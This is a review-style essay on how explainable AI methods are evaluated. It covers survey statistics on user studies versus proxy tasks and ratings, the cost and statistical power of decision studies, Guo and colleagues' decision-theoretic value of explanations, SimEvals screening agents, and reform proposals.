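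Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone make a decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, the map adds no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

The survey found that 76% of papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete effect of explainability on some later task, but only 11% included user studies. At least 65% therefore reported or discussed such an effect without a user study. Some of these papers may not have needed one, for example if explainability helped the researchers with their own debugging.

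Other researchers rely on examples alone. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers evaluated explanations only with anecdotal evidence. Researchers typically print a few explanations, such as a saliency map that highlights the dog in a photograph, and leave readers to judge whether they look sensible. But the researchers can choose which examples to print, and a map that looks sensible may not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

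Suh and colleagues found similar gaps among the 109 papers that mentioned human evaluation in the abstract but didn't conduct any. Some compared explanations with labels people had written earlier. Others said their method was explainable by design and therefore needed no experiment, or took for granted that a short explanation in plain language would be clear.

### What user studies measure

A common complaint is that studies involving people depend too much on questionnaires. Shymanski and colleagues cite two earlier reviews to this effect. Lopes and colleagues found that much of the literature evaluates explanations by asking users how satisfied they are, and van der Waa and colleagues found that many papers relied heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence.

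Two larger reviews provide numbers to check this. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched five years of nine HCI and AI conferences for papers that mentioned both explanations and some kind of user study, and collected 97. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 papers describing 77 studies of AI systems that support decisions. They excluded systems that analyse images, as well as robots and chatbots that explain their own actions.

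| What the study measured | Rong and colleagues (97 papers) | Kim, Maathuis and Sent (77 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 31 (32%) | 46 (60%) |
| Understanding, rated by the user | 22 (23%) | 31 (40%), rated or tested |
| Understanding, tested with a proxy task | 25 (26%) | Included in the row above |
| Satisfaction | 10 (10%) | 22 (29%) |
| Performance on the task | 20 (21%) | 20 (26%) |

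(The figures in the first column are counts from Rong and colleagues' list of papers. A study can appear in several rows.)

The two reviews differ most in the share of papers that measured trust, probably because they used different search terms. Kim, Maathuis and Sent searched for abstracts containing "meaningful", "understandable", "interpretable" or any word beginning with "trust". They acknowledge that this skewed their sample towards studies of trust and understanding. Rong and colleagues did not include trust in their search terms, and the share of papers measuring it in their review was about half as large.

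The reviews roughly agree that researchers measured performance in between a fifth and a quarter of cases. Decision accuracy must be somewhat rarer, because the reviews also count other measures as performance. Rong and colleagues include a paper that measured only how fast people finished the task and one that measured how often they won at chess. Kim, Maathuis and Sent also count users' ratings of performance.

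Proxy tasks are less dominant than their critics might suggest. In the set compiled by Rong and colleagues, 25 papers tested understanding with a proxy task, 20 measured how well people performed with the AI's help, and only five did both. Two of those five reported the nutrition and apartment experiments. The other 20 papers with a proxy task therefore contain no direct evidence on whether doing well at it goes with making better decisions.

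Ratings have the same problem on a larger scale. Of the 97 papers, 54 measured trust, self-rated understanding, helpfulness or satisfaction, and 45 of those did not measure performance with the AI. (A few of the 54 measured trust only by watching how often people agreed with the AI, so the number that used ratings is slightly lower.)

The ratings that researchers do collect are also hard to combine. Only 19 of the 73 papers reviewed by Kim, Maathuis and Sent used a questionnaire or scale that appeared in at least one of the others, and even those papers often changed it. Four studies used a well-known scale for satisfaction with explanations, which has nine statements with three answers each, but none used it in its original form. Two dropped a statement and offered five answers, one kept only five statements and offered seven answers, and the fourth did not report which version it used.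 A satisfaction score of 4 can therefore mean different things in different papers.

### Where the complaint about ratings holds

Researchers do rely heavily on subjective measures when they study decision support with text or tabular data. Of the 73 papers that Kim, Maathuis and Sent reviewed, 54 (74%) measured only how good the explanation seemed to users or how it affected their experience of the system, not whether people performed better. Some of the 54 may have tested understanding with a proxy task, since the review groups those tests with ratings of understanding. The review's search terms also favoured studies of trust. Even so, the share is large enough to justify the complaint.

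The wider set of HCI and AI papers gives weaker evidence that researchers rely on proxy tasks and self-reports. Trust was the most common measure, but about two-thirds of the papers did not measure it, and slightly more papers tested participants' understanding than asked them to rate it. Fourteen of the papers without a performance measure studied whether explanations help people notice biases, unfairness or faults, which calls for a different measure, so they were not using an easier substitute for decisions.

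Measures also varied by application within this set. Self-rated understanding was most common in studies of recommender systems, such as those that suggest films or music. People use these systems partly for enjoyment, so ratings may measure success directly. Proxy tasks were most common in finance, followed by image classification. Researchers measured performance in games, question answering, detecting deceptive text and sorting documents by topic. Trust ratings appeared in studies of medicine and driving, where accepting wrong advice can do serious harm, so a high rating is not clearly a good result.

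User ratings can't be the main form of evaluation in machine learning, because only about 11% of papers include user studies. Computed tests of faithfulness are far more common. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, also describes current evaluation as "rather technical" and says it pays too little attention to users' needs. If researchers at machine learning conferences stopped using questionnaires, they might still not measure many more of users' decisions.

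If 11% of machine learning papers on explainability include a user study, and 21% to 26% of those studies measure task performance, then roughly 2% to 3% of the papers measure it, or about 14 to 18 of the 617. This estimate combines the surveys and assumes that user studies at machine learning conferences resemble those in the two reviews. The real number could be lower, since HCI researchers have more experience running experiments with people.

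The evidence for healthcare is less specific. According to the healthcare review, most papers on user-centred evaluation focus on understanding, trust and performance, but this doesn't show that researchers measure performance as often as the other two.

### Comparisons with no explanation

A study that measures decisions can fail to show whether explanations help if every participant receives one. Rong and colleagues warn that when researchers only compare explanation methods with each other, one will always perform best, even if people would have done as well without any explanation. In the second fraud experiment, for instance, TreeSHAP would have looked successful if compared only with the other two explanation methods, but analysts lost slightly less money when they saw only the AI's score.

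About half of the papers reviewed by Rong and colleagues included a no-explanation baseline. The review's table of these comparisons lists 49 of the 97 papers, though it may be incomplete and a few of its entries compare a transparent model with a black box. Pičulin and colleagues, however, conclude that most user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations.

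The two findings are compatible, because Rong and colleagues drew their papers from selective conferences, where reviewers may demand a control group. The kind of measure may also affect whether a study has one. A study that asks people how satisfied they are with an explanation has no obvious control group, because people who saw no explanation have nothing to rate. In Müller's review of saliency maps, which covered only studies of human performance, 47 of 68 studies (69%) had a no-explanation baseline.

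Kim, Maathuis and Sent can't settle the matter because they included only studies that compared at least two conditions, which could be two kinds of explanation or even two ways of displaying the same explanation.

Only four of the 82 healthcare papers explicitly compared several explanation methods, and 55 used a single one. The 78 papers without such a comparison would be of little help to a hospital choosing between feature attributions and similar past cases, however well they measured doctors' decisions.

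### Who takes part

The surveys seem to disagree about whether researchers recruit the right people. Kim, Maathuis and Sent found that 44 of 77 studies (57%) recruited the system's intended users. Of these, 26 recruited experts such as doctors and teachers, and 18 recruited lay users such as patients or online chess players. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies poorly represented real users and applications.

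The second standard is stricter, which explains part of the difference. Intended users may still do an artificial task, as the professional analysts did in the first fraud experiment, where half of the transactions were fraudulent. The first standard is also easy to meet in some settings. Any adult who uses social media counts as an intended user of a tool that flags fake news, but a system that helps surgeons has to be tested with surgeons.

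Evaluation practice also varies by field. Kim, Maathuis and Sent classed 12 of 16 healthcare papers and eight of nine education papers as tests of a real task with its intended users, but only a third of the 48 papers in other fields. Across all fields, 36 of 73 papers met that description.

In the larger healthcare review, 75 of 82 papers involved mainly people with medical training. That proportion overstates how common such participants are, because the researchers had already excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as laypeople who judged predictions about breast cancer. They had also excluded 39 papers that did not evaluate the explanations.

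Studies that test the intended users tend to be small. In the review by Kim, Maathuis and Sent, studies with expert users averaged 24 participants, compared with 165 for studies whose participants were not the intended users. In the healthcare review, about half of the quantitative studies (21) had 16 participants or fewer. If researchers split 16 people into two groups, they can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. The average effect of adding explanations to AI advice is less than 0.1 standard deviations. Having each doctor work both with and without explanations would help, but 16 participants would still be far too few to detect an effect that small.

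Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Researchers often used college students in place of specialists. In many studies, they asked only whether a method was explainable, yes or no, or whether it was better than an alternative with obvious grammatical or logical mistakes.

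## Why the easier measures persist

Cost is the best-documented reason researchers avoid studies with people. Critics also blame the way conferences choose papers. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly personal accounts and inferences from what gets published.

### What studies with people cost

The most direct evidence comes from a neighbouring field, AI safety and ethics, where Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their research with people, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

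| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 |
| Ethics compliance | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 |

One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are two people's figures for very different projects, so they don't show how much the costs typically differ.

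Ethics review scored low on average, but technical researchers rated it 1.6, compared with 0.67 among researchers who study AI's effects on society. Interviewees also raised the problem that companies and non-profits, unlike universities, may have no formal ethics board to approve a study.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so their respondents may face different pressures from people who develop explanation methods. There is less evidence from XAI itself, but it supports the same conclusion. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, says that analysts' time is expensive and that researchers often save money by analysing explanations themselves. Only 14% of the papers it reviewed had user studies, with a median of eight participants.

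Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe the same difficulty in the second fraud experiment, which Chen helped to run. The analysts had to leave their normal work to take part, and the experiment required a working fraud model and past transactions whose true outcomes were known. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* notes that user studies are usually left until a system is a late prototype because they are expensive.

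These costs mostly explain why researchers avoid experts and real systems, but not why someone who has already recruited participants would ask for ratings or predictions instead of decisions. In the nutrition study, paying the people who made decisions cost about $565, and paying those who predicted the AI's answers cost about $400, before any website fees. Measuring decisions was cheap because the participants were laypeople, the AI was simulated and the researchers knew the right answers.

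Chen and Talwalkar describe another inexpensive decision study, on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. They and their colleagues used a simplified task and stand-in participants. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score, which a questionnaire alone would not have revealed.

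### Better AI makes decision studies more expensive

A study of overreliance learns only from the cases where the AI is wrong, and those become rarer as AI improves. Suppose a team wants to detect the difference found in the nutrition experiment, where people answered correctly on 63% of wrong advice with one design and 48% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

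wrong-advice trials per design = 7.85 × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.48 × 0.52) / (0.63 − 0.48)² ≈ 170

(The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.) If participants see the AI's mistakes at their natural rate, *e*, the total is:

decisions per design = wrong-advice trials / *e*

The last column of the table shows what happens if the team measures overall decision accuracy instead, assuming that people follow 80% of correct advice with either design. The designs therefore differ only on wrong advice.

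| AI's error rate | Decisions per design, comparing answers to wrong advice | Hours at one minute per decision | Decisions per design, comparing overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 670 | 11 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 1,700 | 28 | 12,000 |
| 5% | 3,400 | 56 | 47,000 |
| 1% | 17,000 | 280 | 1.1 million |

When the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 5%, comparing two designs by how people respond to wrong advice takes five times as many decisions. Comparing them by overall accuracy takes more than 20 times as many, because the accuracy gap between the designs shrinks from 3.75 percentage points to 0.75.

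The fraud analysts needed roughly one minute for each decision. A study with 24 experts, the average in the review by Kim, Maathuis and Sent, would need 140 decisions from each expert per design at an error rate of 5%. At that pace, testing two designs would take each expert nearly five hours. A well-funded team could do this, but it would be much harder if each case took a radiologist ten minutes.

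The calculation assumes that every answer is independent, which is optimistic. If each person sees six pieces of wrong advice and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 50% more trials. Having each person use both designs can offset some of this increase.

Forward simulation avoids the problem because participants' predictions count whether the AI is right or wrong. About 170 predictions per design would be enough to detect the same 15-point gap in simulation accuracy, however good the AI is. Simulation studies therefore become even cheaper relative to decision studies as AI improves.

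Researchers can run a smaller study by showing participants more of the AI's mistakes than they would normally see. A study in which the AI is wrong a quarter of the time needs only 670 decisions per design, even if the real system is wrong 5% of the time. But people may check advice more carefully when they keep finding mistakes in it, so the result might not apply to the real system. This concern about unrealistic mixes of cases came up in both the fraud experiments and the mammogram study.

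An interviewee in the study by Bo and colleagues pointed out that researchers can't always test frequently updated models with people. Recomputing a score for a new version takes little effort, while repeating a decision study requires participants again.

### Convenience and missing know-how

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. The main results come from 34 respondents, about 70% of them in universities, who had used methods that explain a model after training. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

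| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this explanation method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% |
| How did you evaluate whether explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | A quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | A user study | 11.8% |
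| | Did not evaluate correctness | 23.5% |

The 52.9% chose an explanation method for its convenience, not a way of evaluating it, so the figure doesn't prove that people choose easy measures because they are easy. The question about evaluation was about correctness, and a user study is not an obvious way to check whether an explanation reflects what the model does. The 11.8% is also only four people, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 27%.

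In the survey, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. They will probably use whatever measure comes with their software, or none. Yet about three quarters of all respondents said that explanations had helped their project moderately or significantly. These answers are self-reports, and the survey could not check them against results.

The survey did not examine why so few people ran user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers may avoid these studies because they are slower and more expensive, but label the remark anecdotal.

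A shortage of agreed measures may add to the problem. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In a talk there called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", Stumpf said that many studies never involve people and that the field lacks consistent measures of understanding, satisfaction, trust and reliance. She did not attribute this to publication incentives. Participants also found that their initial list of evaluation criteria concentrated on technical properties, and that criteria such as the joint performance of people and AI were missing or poorly defined.

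However, a lack of agreement can't explain why researchers prefer computed scores, because they don't agree on those either, as Stumpf said in the same talk. Another speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications. The difference is that a researcher can compute an imperfect score in an afternoon, while even an imperfect decision study needs a task, participants and known answers.

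Researchers' training also affects which measures they use. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9, against 0.87 for researchers who study AI's social effects, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that explanation research in human-computer interaction usually starts from what users need to do, and that machine learning papers often leave this out. If researchers who build explanation methods rarely work with people who know how to run experiments, they will tend to evaluate their methods with the tools they already have.

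### Do conferences reward the easier measures?

According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% of explainability papers at three leading machine learning conferences proposed a new method as their main contribution. A team that needs to show that its method beats earlier ones can do so quickly with a computed score, but a decision study would take months and might find no difference.

But the survey covered only published papers. Without comparing them with rejected papers, it can't show whether conferences favour new methods or researchers simply submit more papers on them. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account, Srinivas (2026), one of the survey's researchers, describes organising a 2023 workshop specifically for practical applications of XAI that received few application papers. Rejections at the workshop can't explain the low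 number of submissions, though researchers may have avoided such work because they expected it to do badly elsewhere.

Public rankings encourage researchers to use computed scores. Schuff and colleagues studied HotpotQA, a question-answering test in which each system supports its answer with sentences from Wikipedia. Its public leaderboard ranks systems partly on these explanations. The main score measures how closely the answer and the chosen sentences match those selected by human annotators. A new system needs this score to appear in the ranking, so even a researcher who doubts the score has a reason to report it.

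Schuff and colleagues asked 75 crowd workers to rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the computed scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The correlation between the main score and the ratings also fell over time, from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. They attribute this decline to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. But it could also be noise, since only ten real systems were submitted over several years. The study compared the scores only with ratings, so it doesn't show how well the scores track decisions.

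Hertzmann (2023), in *The Curse of Performative User Studies*, complains that reviewers in computer graphics and computer vision demand user studies too often, and that authors add hasty online surveys to satisfy them. He reports that he and his collaborators ran the same kind of evaluation with several crowdsourcing methods and reached opposite conclusions. They published all the studies, but he suspects that others repeat such studies until one favours their method.

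His essay is one researcher's opinion and is not about XAI, but it suggests how reviewers could keep self-reports in use without opposing research on people. A reviewer who asks only for "a user study" will accept a questionnaire, which is the quickest kind of study to run.

Figures from other conferences fit his account loosely. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in about 19% of explainability papers at a leading computer vision conference and 20% at a leading language-processing conference, compared with 11% at the three machine learning conferences. The published fractions suggest that the first two percentages come from only 26 and 56 papers. Reviewers' demands are one possible reason for the gap. Another is that laypeople can easily judge pictures and text, which makes user studies cheaper in those fields.

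In separate position papers, Pičulin and colleagues ask the AI community to value good user studies more highly, and Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to treat evaluation design as a contribution in its own right. Both requests imply that such work gets too little credit, but neither request is evidence of how reviewers score it. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, publication and career effects were among the lowest-rated barriers, but they mattered a great deal to some individuals, including a student who found it hard to establish credibility while working between human-computer interaction and theoretical AI, two fields with incompatible publication norms.

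### The risk of finding nothing

Decision studies are a poor choice for researchers who need a positive result, because such a study is likely to produce a null result even if the explanations work. In the larger meta-analysis, the average benefit of adding explanations to AI advice was 0.09 standard deviations. If the true benefit is that small, an experiment with 50 people per group has only about a 7% chance of finding a significant one.

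It is less clear whether reviewers punish null results. In a blog post prompted by a rejected paper, Bowers argues that machine learning reviewers apply the wrong standard to research that challenges existing work, but this is a single complaint and does not concern explanations. Null results on explanations have been published, including the second fraud experiment and the experiment on income and reoffending. The average effect in the meta-analysis could hardly be so close to zero if journals published only clear successes.

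That doesn't rule out a milder bias, because published papers can't show how many null results researchers never wrote up. A stronger test would follow a set of planned studies from registration to publication and compare how often positive and null results are written up and published. To test reviewers' preferences, researchers could look at conferences with public reviews and check whether similar papers score differently depending on how they evaluate explanations.

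### When cheap tests are the right choice

Even if every incentive changed, testing each idea on real decisions would be wasteful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, the review by Nauta and colleagues, collects arguments for evaluation without users. A method may be too immature to show to people, or an experiment might be unethical. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of explanations, too many to test on people. Users may also prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which would penalise methods that describe a complicated model more accurately.

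Easier measures can save a lot of time. If a team has 20 candidate designs and an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, testing all the designs on 3,400 decisions each would take about 1,100 hours at one minute per decision. Using an easier test to cut the list to three would reduce this to about 170 hours. But if the easier test is unrelated to decision accuracy, the best design has only a 15% chance of making the list, the same as if the team picked three at random. Screening is worthwhile only if the easier test removes bad designs more often than good ones.

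Checking explanations for technical faults is the easiest of these measures to defend. Stumpf and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether an explanation is technically sound before they test it on users. If an engineer needs to know which features a model relies on, and the explanation names the wrong ones, there is no reason to test it on participants. The argument is weaker when a person is judging a single decision. Fok and Weld pointed out that an explanation can then help someone verify an answer without describing how the model reached it.

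Chen and Talwalkar propose a screening test closer to the real task. A trained model makes the decision using the information a participant would see, as in Martin and colleagues' analysis of the fraud data. An explanation that doesn't improve the model's decisions may contain little useful information. But an explanation can also help by drawing a person's attention to something already on the screen, and a trained model might not need that help. Chen and Talwalkar accept that the test does not imitate human decision-making and should not replace user studies.

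*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) compares good practice to drug development, where small trials come first and a large trial follows if they succeed. The comparison supports starting small, but even small drug trials involve people, and the comparison depends on the large trial taking place. Most XAI papers at machine learning conferences report no further test after the computed one, so an error in this early screening would go unnoticed.

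## Tests that would predict decisions better

Proxy tasks and self-reports would be safer to rely on if researchers checked them against decisions, and there are proposals for doing this at each stage of a project. Before recruiting anyone, a team can calculate whether better use of the available information could improve the decision. It can then train a machine learning model to do the user's task and drop the explanations that don't help the model. That leaves fewer designs to test on people, and a good experiment can also show whether the team would have chosen the same design using a proxy task or self-reports.

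### How much could an explanation help?

In Guo and colleagues' method, a team first defines the decision by listing the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine which action is best, the payoff for each combination of action and facts, and the information the user will have. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, because nobody finds out whether the patient was ill.

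The team then calculates R, the best average payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker could get from some information V:

R(V) = average, over everything V might show, of the highest expected payoff that any action offers

Three differences follow from this:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(nothing)

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H)

behavioural value = average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it

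X is everything known about the case. "Nothing" means knowing only how common each outcome is. H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and R(H) is the score the ideal decision-maker would get knowing only those decisions.

In a hypothetical example with 100 used cars, an AI has data on each car's mileage but not on whether it has a new engine. The buyer can see both.

| Cars | Number | Fairly priced | AI's verdict | Best verdict |
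|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | 40 | 32 | Fair | Fair |
| High mileage, original engine | 40 | 8 | Overpriced | Overpriced |
| High mileage, new engine | 20 | 14 | Overpriced | Fair |

A buyer's score is the percentage of cars they judge correctly. Someone who knows only that 54 of the 100 cars are fairly priced should call every car fair, which scores 54%. An ideal buyer who uses both mileage and engine scores (32 + 32 + 14) / 100 = 78%, so the theoretic value is 78 − 54 = 24 percentage points. If real buyers always follow the AI, they score (32 + 32 + 6) / 100 = 70%, which leaves a human-complementary value of 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points.

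Now the team adds a feature attribution that shows a large deduction for mileage and no entry for the engine. Half the buyers notice the gap and overrule the AI on every car with a new engine. Average accuracy rises to 74%, a behavioural value of 4 points. This is half the largest gain any explanation could have achieved here, though 4 points looks disappointing on its own.

Different payoffs can reverse this result. Suppose buying a fairly priced car gains 1 point, buying an overpriced one loses 3, and walking away scores 0. Buying a high-mileage car with a new engine then loses 0.2 points on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2), so the ideal buyer walks away, as the AI advises. Buyers who follow the AI earn 8 points per 100 cars, the most anyone could earn with this information. If the same explanation changed their behaviour in the same way, they would earn 6.

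### Why an ideal user gains nothing

The attribution was useless to the ideal buyer even under the first set of payoffs. She already knew that high-mileage cars with new engines are usually fairly priced, so she would have overruled the AI anyway. She could also have worked out the attribution herself, because a program computed it from the input and the prediction. If the user can see everything the AI used, she could work out the prediction too, so it is also redundant.

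Explanations could help real buyers, who don't reason perfectly. Guo and colleagues describe people who miss useful information in the case, and an explanation can make the relevant facts easier for them to find. Others have sound beliefs but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation may help them judge whether the AI is right, if they compare its reasons with their own knowledge. People who know nothing about the task can't make that comparison, so they need direct information, such as the probability that the AI's answer is correct.

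Guo and colleagues use this reasoning to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer. People can't verify a particular answer from a summary of how often the AI is wrong, but the summary may help them make better use of what they know.

### Estimates from earlier experiments

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends calculating an explanation's theoretic and human-complementary values before testing it with people. If either value is small, the task is poorly suited to finding a benefit.

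Two earlier experiments illustrate the contrast. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting words improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews improved it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Their decisions already reflected most of what the explanations could convey, and no explanation raised or lowered accuracy by more than 2 points.

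Guo and colleagues say the calculation would have predicted the second result. That is plausible, but they did the calculation after the results were known and for only two experiments. In the fake-review experiment, randomly highlighted words improved accuracy by 7 points, nearly as much as the real highlights. Random highlights should carry less information about whether a review is fake, so a team that chose explanations by their information content could have badly underestimated how much random highlights help. Guo and colleagues also caution that such a ranking may not match how useful the explanations are.

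The ceiling is also hard to estimate for pictures and text. Every photograph is different, so an ideal decision-maker who had seen the answers could score 100% by remembering each photograph's answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the groups predict outcomes almost as well in new data. But grouping discards details that people can see, so people could in principle beat the calculated ceiling. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend also giving participants the grouped information, which the two earlier experiments had not done.

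A more basic difficulty is that the payoffs may leave out something the user cares about. One reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explains that the department mistreats women, she might choose physics in protest. That would lower her expected score, but it would not necessarily be a bad decision. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the team has described the decision wrongly.

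### Training a model to do the user's task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, work out in detail the kind of screening test that Chen and Talwalkar propose. The method, SimEvals, has three steps:

1. Build a set of examples. Each contains what a participant would see, including the explanation, and the correct answer to the participant's question.
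2. Train a machine learning model, which they call an agent, to give that answer.
3. Test the agent on new examples, and repeat the process for each explanation method.

If the agent does much better with one explanation than another, the first contains more usable information for that question. Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks.

The first task was forward simulation, and its human scores came from Hase and Bansal's experiment. In the second, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and judged whether the price would rise if the furniture were longer. In the third, participants looked for a fault in a model's training data, where someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowd workers for each of the last two tasks, 20 per condition.

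| Task | Information | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Effect of a longer item | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Fault in the data | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
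| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

(SHAP is a feature attribution method, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The agents in the first two tasks learned from 16 examples, about as many as people practised on.)

When agents given different explanations differed widely in performance, people given those explanations did too. LIME was by far the best explanation for the furniture question and nearly useless for finding the data fault, where SHAP and GAM worked well. A team that picked one popular method for both tasks would have chosen badly for at least one. The agents also helped determine how many cases to show people. With SHAP, the agents found the data fault 63% of the time from one case and almost always from 100, so Chen and colleagues showed people plots that combined 1,000 cases.

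The match on forward simulation is less impressive. Chen and colleagues tested only two of Hase and Bansal's five methods, and left out the other three because they had not outperformed those two in tests with people. Including all five would have been a harder test, because the agents would also have had to rank those three low.

### What the agent misses

The agents were usually far more accurate than people, so their scores can't predict how well people will do. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues advise researchers to ignore small differences between agents.

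People can also misread an explanation. Participants with SHAP scores answered the furniture question correctly 41% of the time (95% interval about 35% to 48%), so they probably did worse than guessing. In pilot studies, some participants wrongly inferred from a positive score for length that a longer item would cost more. Chen and colleagues shortened the instructions to discourage this. An agent learns what the scores mean from the correct answers, so the wording of the instructions can't mislead it.

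Another difference is that pilot participants struggled with three or more features, while an agent may do better with more. An agent also can't get bored, skip the explanation or defer to the AI. It may learn to use an unfaithful explanation that would mislead a person, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness separately.

None of the three tasks involved a decision made with an AI's advice. In the furniture and data-fault tasks, the model being explained changed from question to question, so the explanation contained facts about that particular model that nobody could work out from the input and prediction. In ordinary decision support, the model stays the same and its explanations contain nothing new for an ideal user, so a well-trained agent might not need them. The method may therefore work better for debugging than for advice.

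### Comparisons that human studies need

The remaining uncertainty is about people, and an experiment can resolve it only if it includes the right groups.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Advice alone against no AI | The effect of the advice |
| Advice with an empty explanation against advice alone | The effect of having something extra to read |
| Advice with a real explanation against advice with an empty one | The effect of the explanation's content |
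| Advice with a real explanation against advice alone | Whether the explanation is worth adding |
| People with advice and an explanation against the better of the AI alone and people alone | Whether there is complementary performance |

Shymanski and colleagues argue that comparing explanations with no explanation is a flawed test, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied. This is a good reason to add empty explanations when a study measures satisfaction, but a study of decisions still needs a group that gets advice alone, since that is what users would get if the team left the explanation out. Their chess experiment would have looked like a success if it had compared useful explanations only with empty ones, although useful explanations did not clearly beat no explanation.

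Researchers should also report results for right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can recalculate overall accuracy for an AI with a different error rate.

All these groups and outcomes create many chances to find an effect by chance alone. If no explanation has any effect, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Preregistration limits this problem. Before collecting data, researchers publicly record their main outcome, sample size, planned comparisons and rules for excluding participants. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers will know which comparisons they had planned.

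More user studies might not help much without clear guidelines. Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that researchers adopted user studies quickly and without such guidelines, and that the findings are now confusing and hard to compare.

### Two proposals for reform

Pičulin and colleagues want better user studies and less reliance on functional evaluation. They found missing baselines and unrealistic settings in the studies they reviewed, and most of the studies were also hard to reproduce and did not discuss their limitations. They think explainable AI is meant to meet society's needs, so only studies with people can show whether a method is valuable.

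Moshkovitz and colleagues propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", which keeps computed scores for properties such as stability or sparsity but treats the usefulness of each property as a hypothesis. Before using a score as a stand-in for a specific task, researchers would have to show that explanations with more of the property improve people's performance on that task. Such scores would reduce the number of human studies but not replace them.

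This proposal is more practical for a team with many candidate designs, but it depends on the studies Pičulin and colleagues are asking for, because a score validated against a badly designed experiment is no better than that experiment.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also provide a checklist of five criteria for papers. They say earlier work has met each one, though perhaps no single paper has met them all.

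| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A precise objective | A circular or undefined goal |
| Falsifiable claims | An experiment could prove the claim wrong | Claims assumed without evidence |
| Faithfulness | A clear objective and a matching test | A picture offered as proof |
| Application | A specific real-world use | Vague claims such as "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | Tests with users in the intended setting | Only synthetic metrics |

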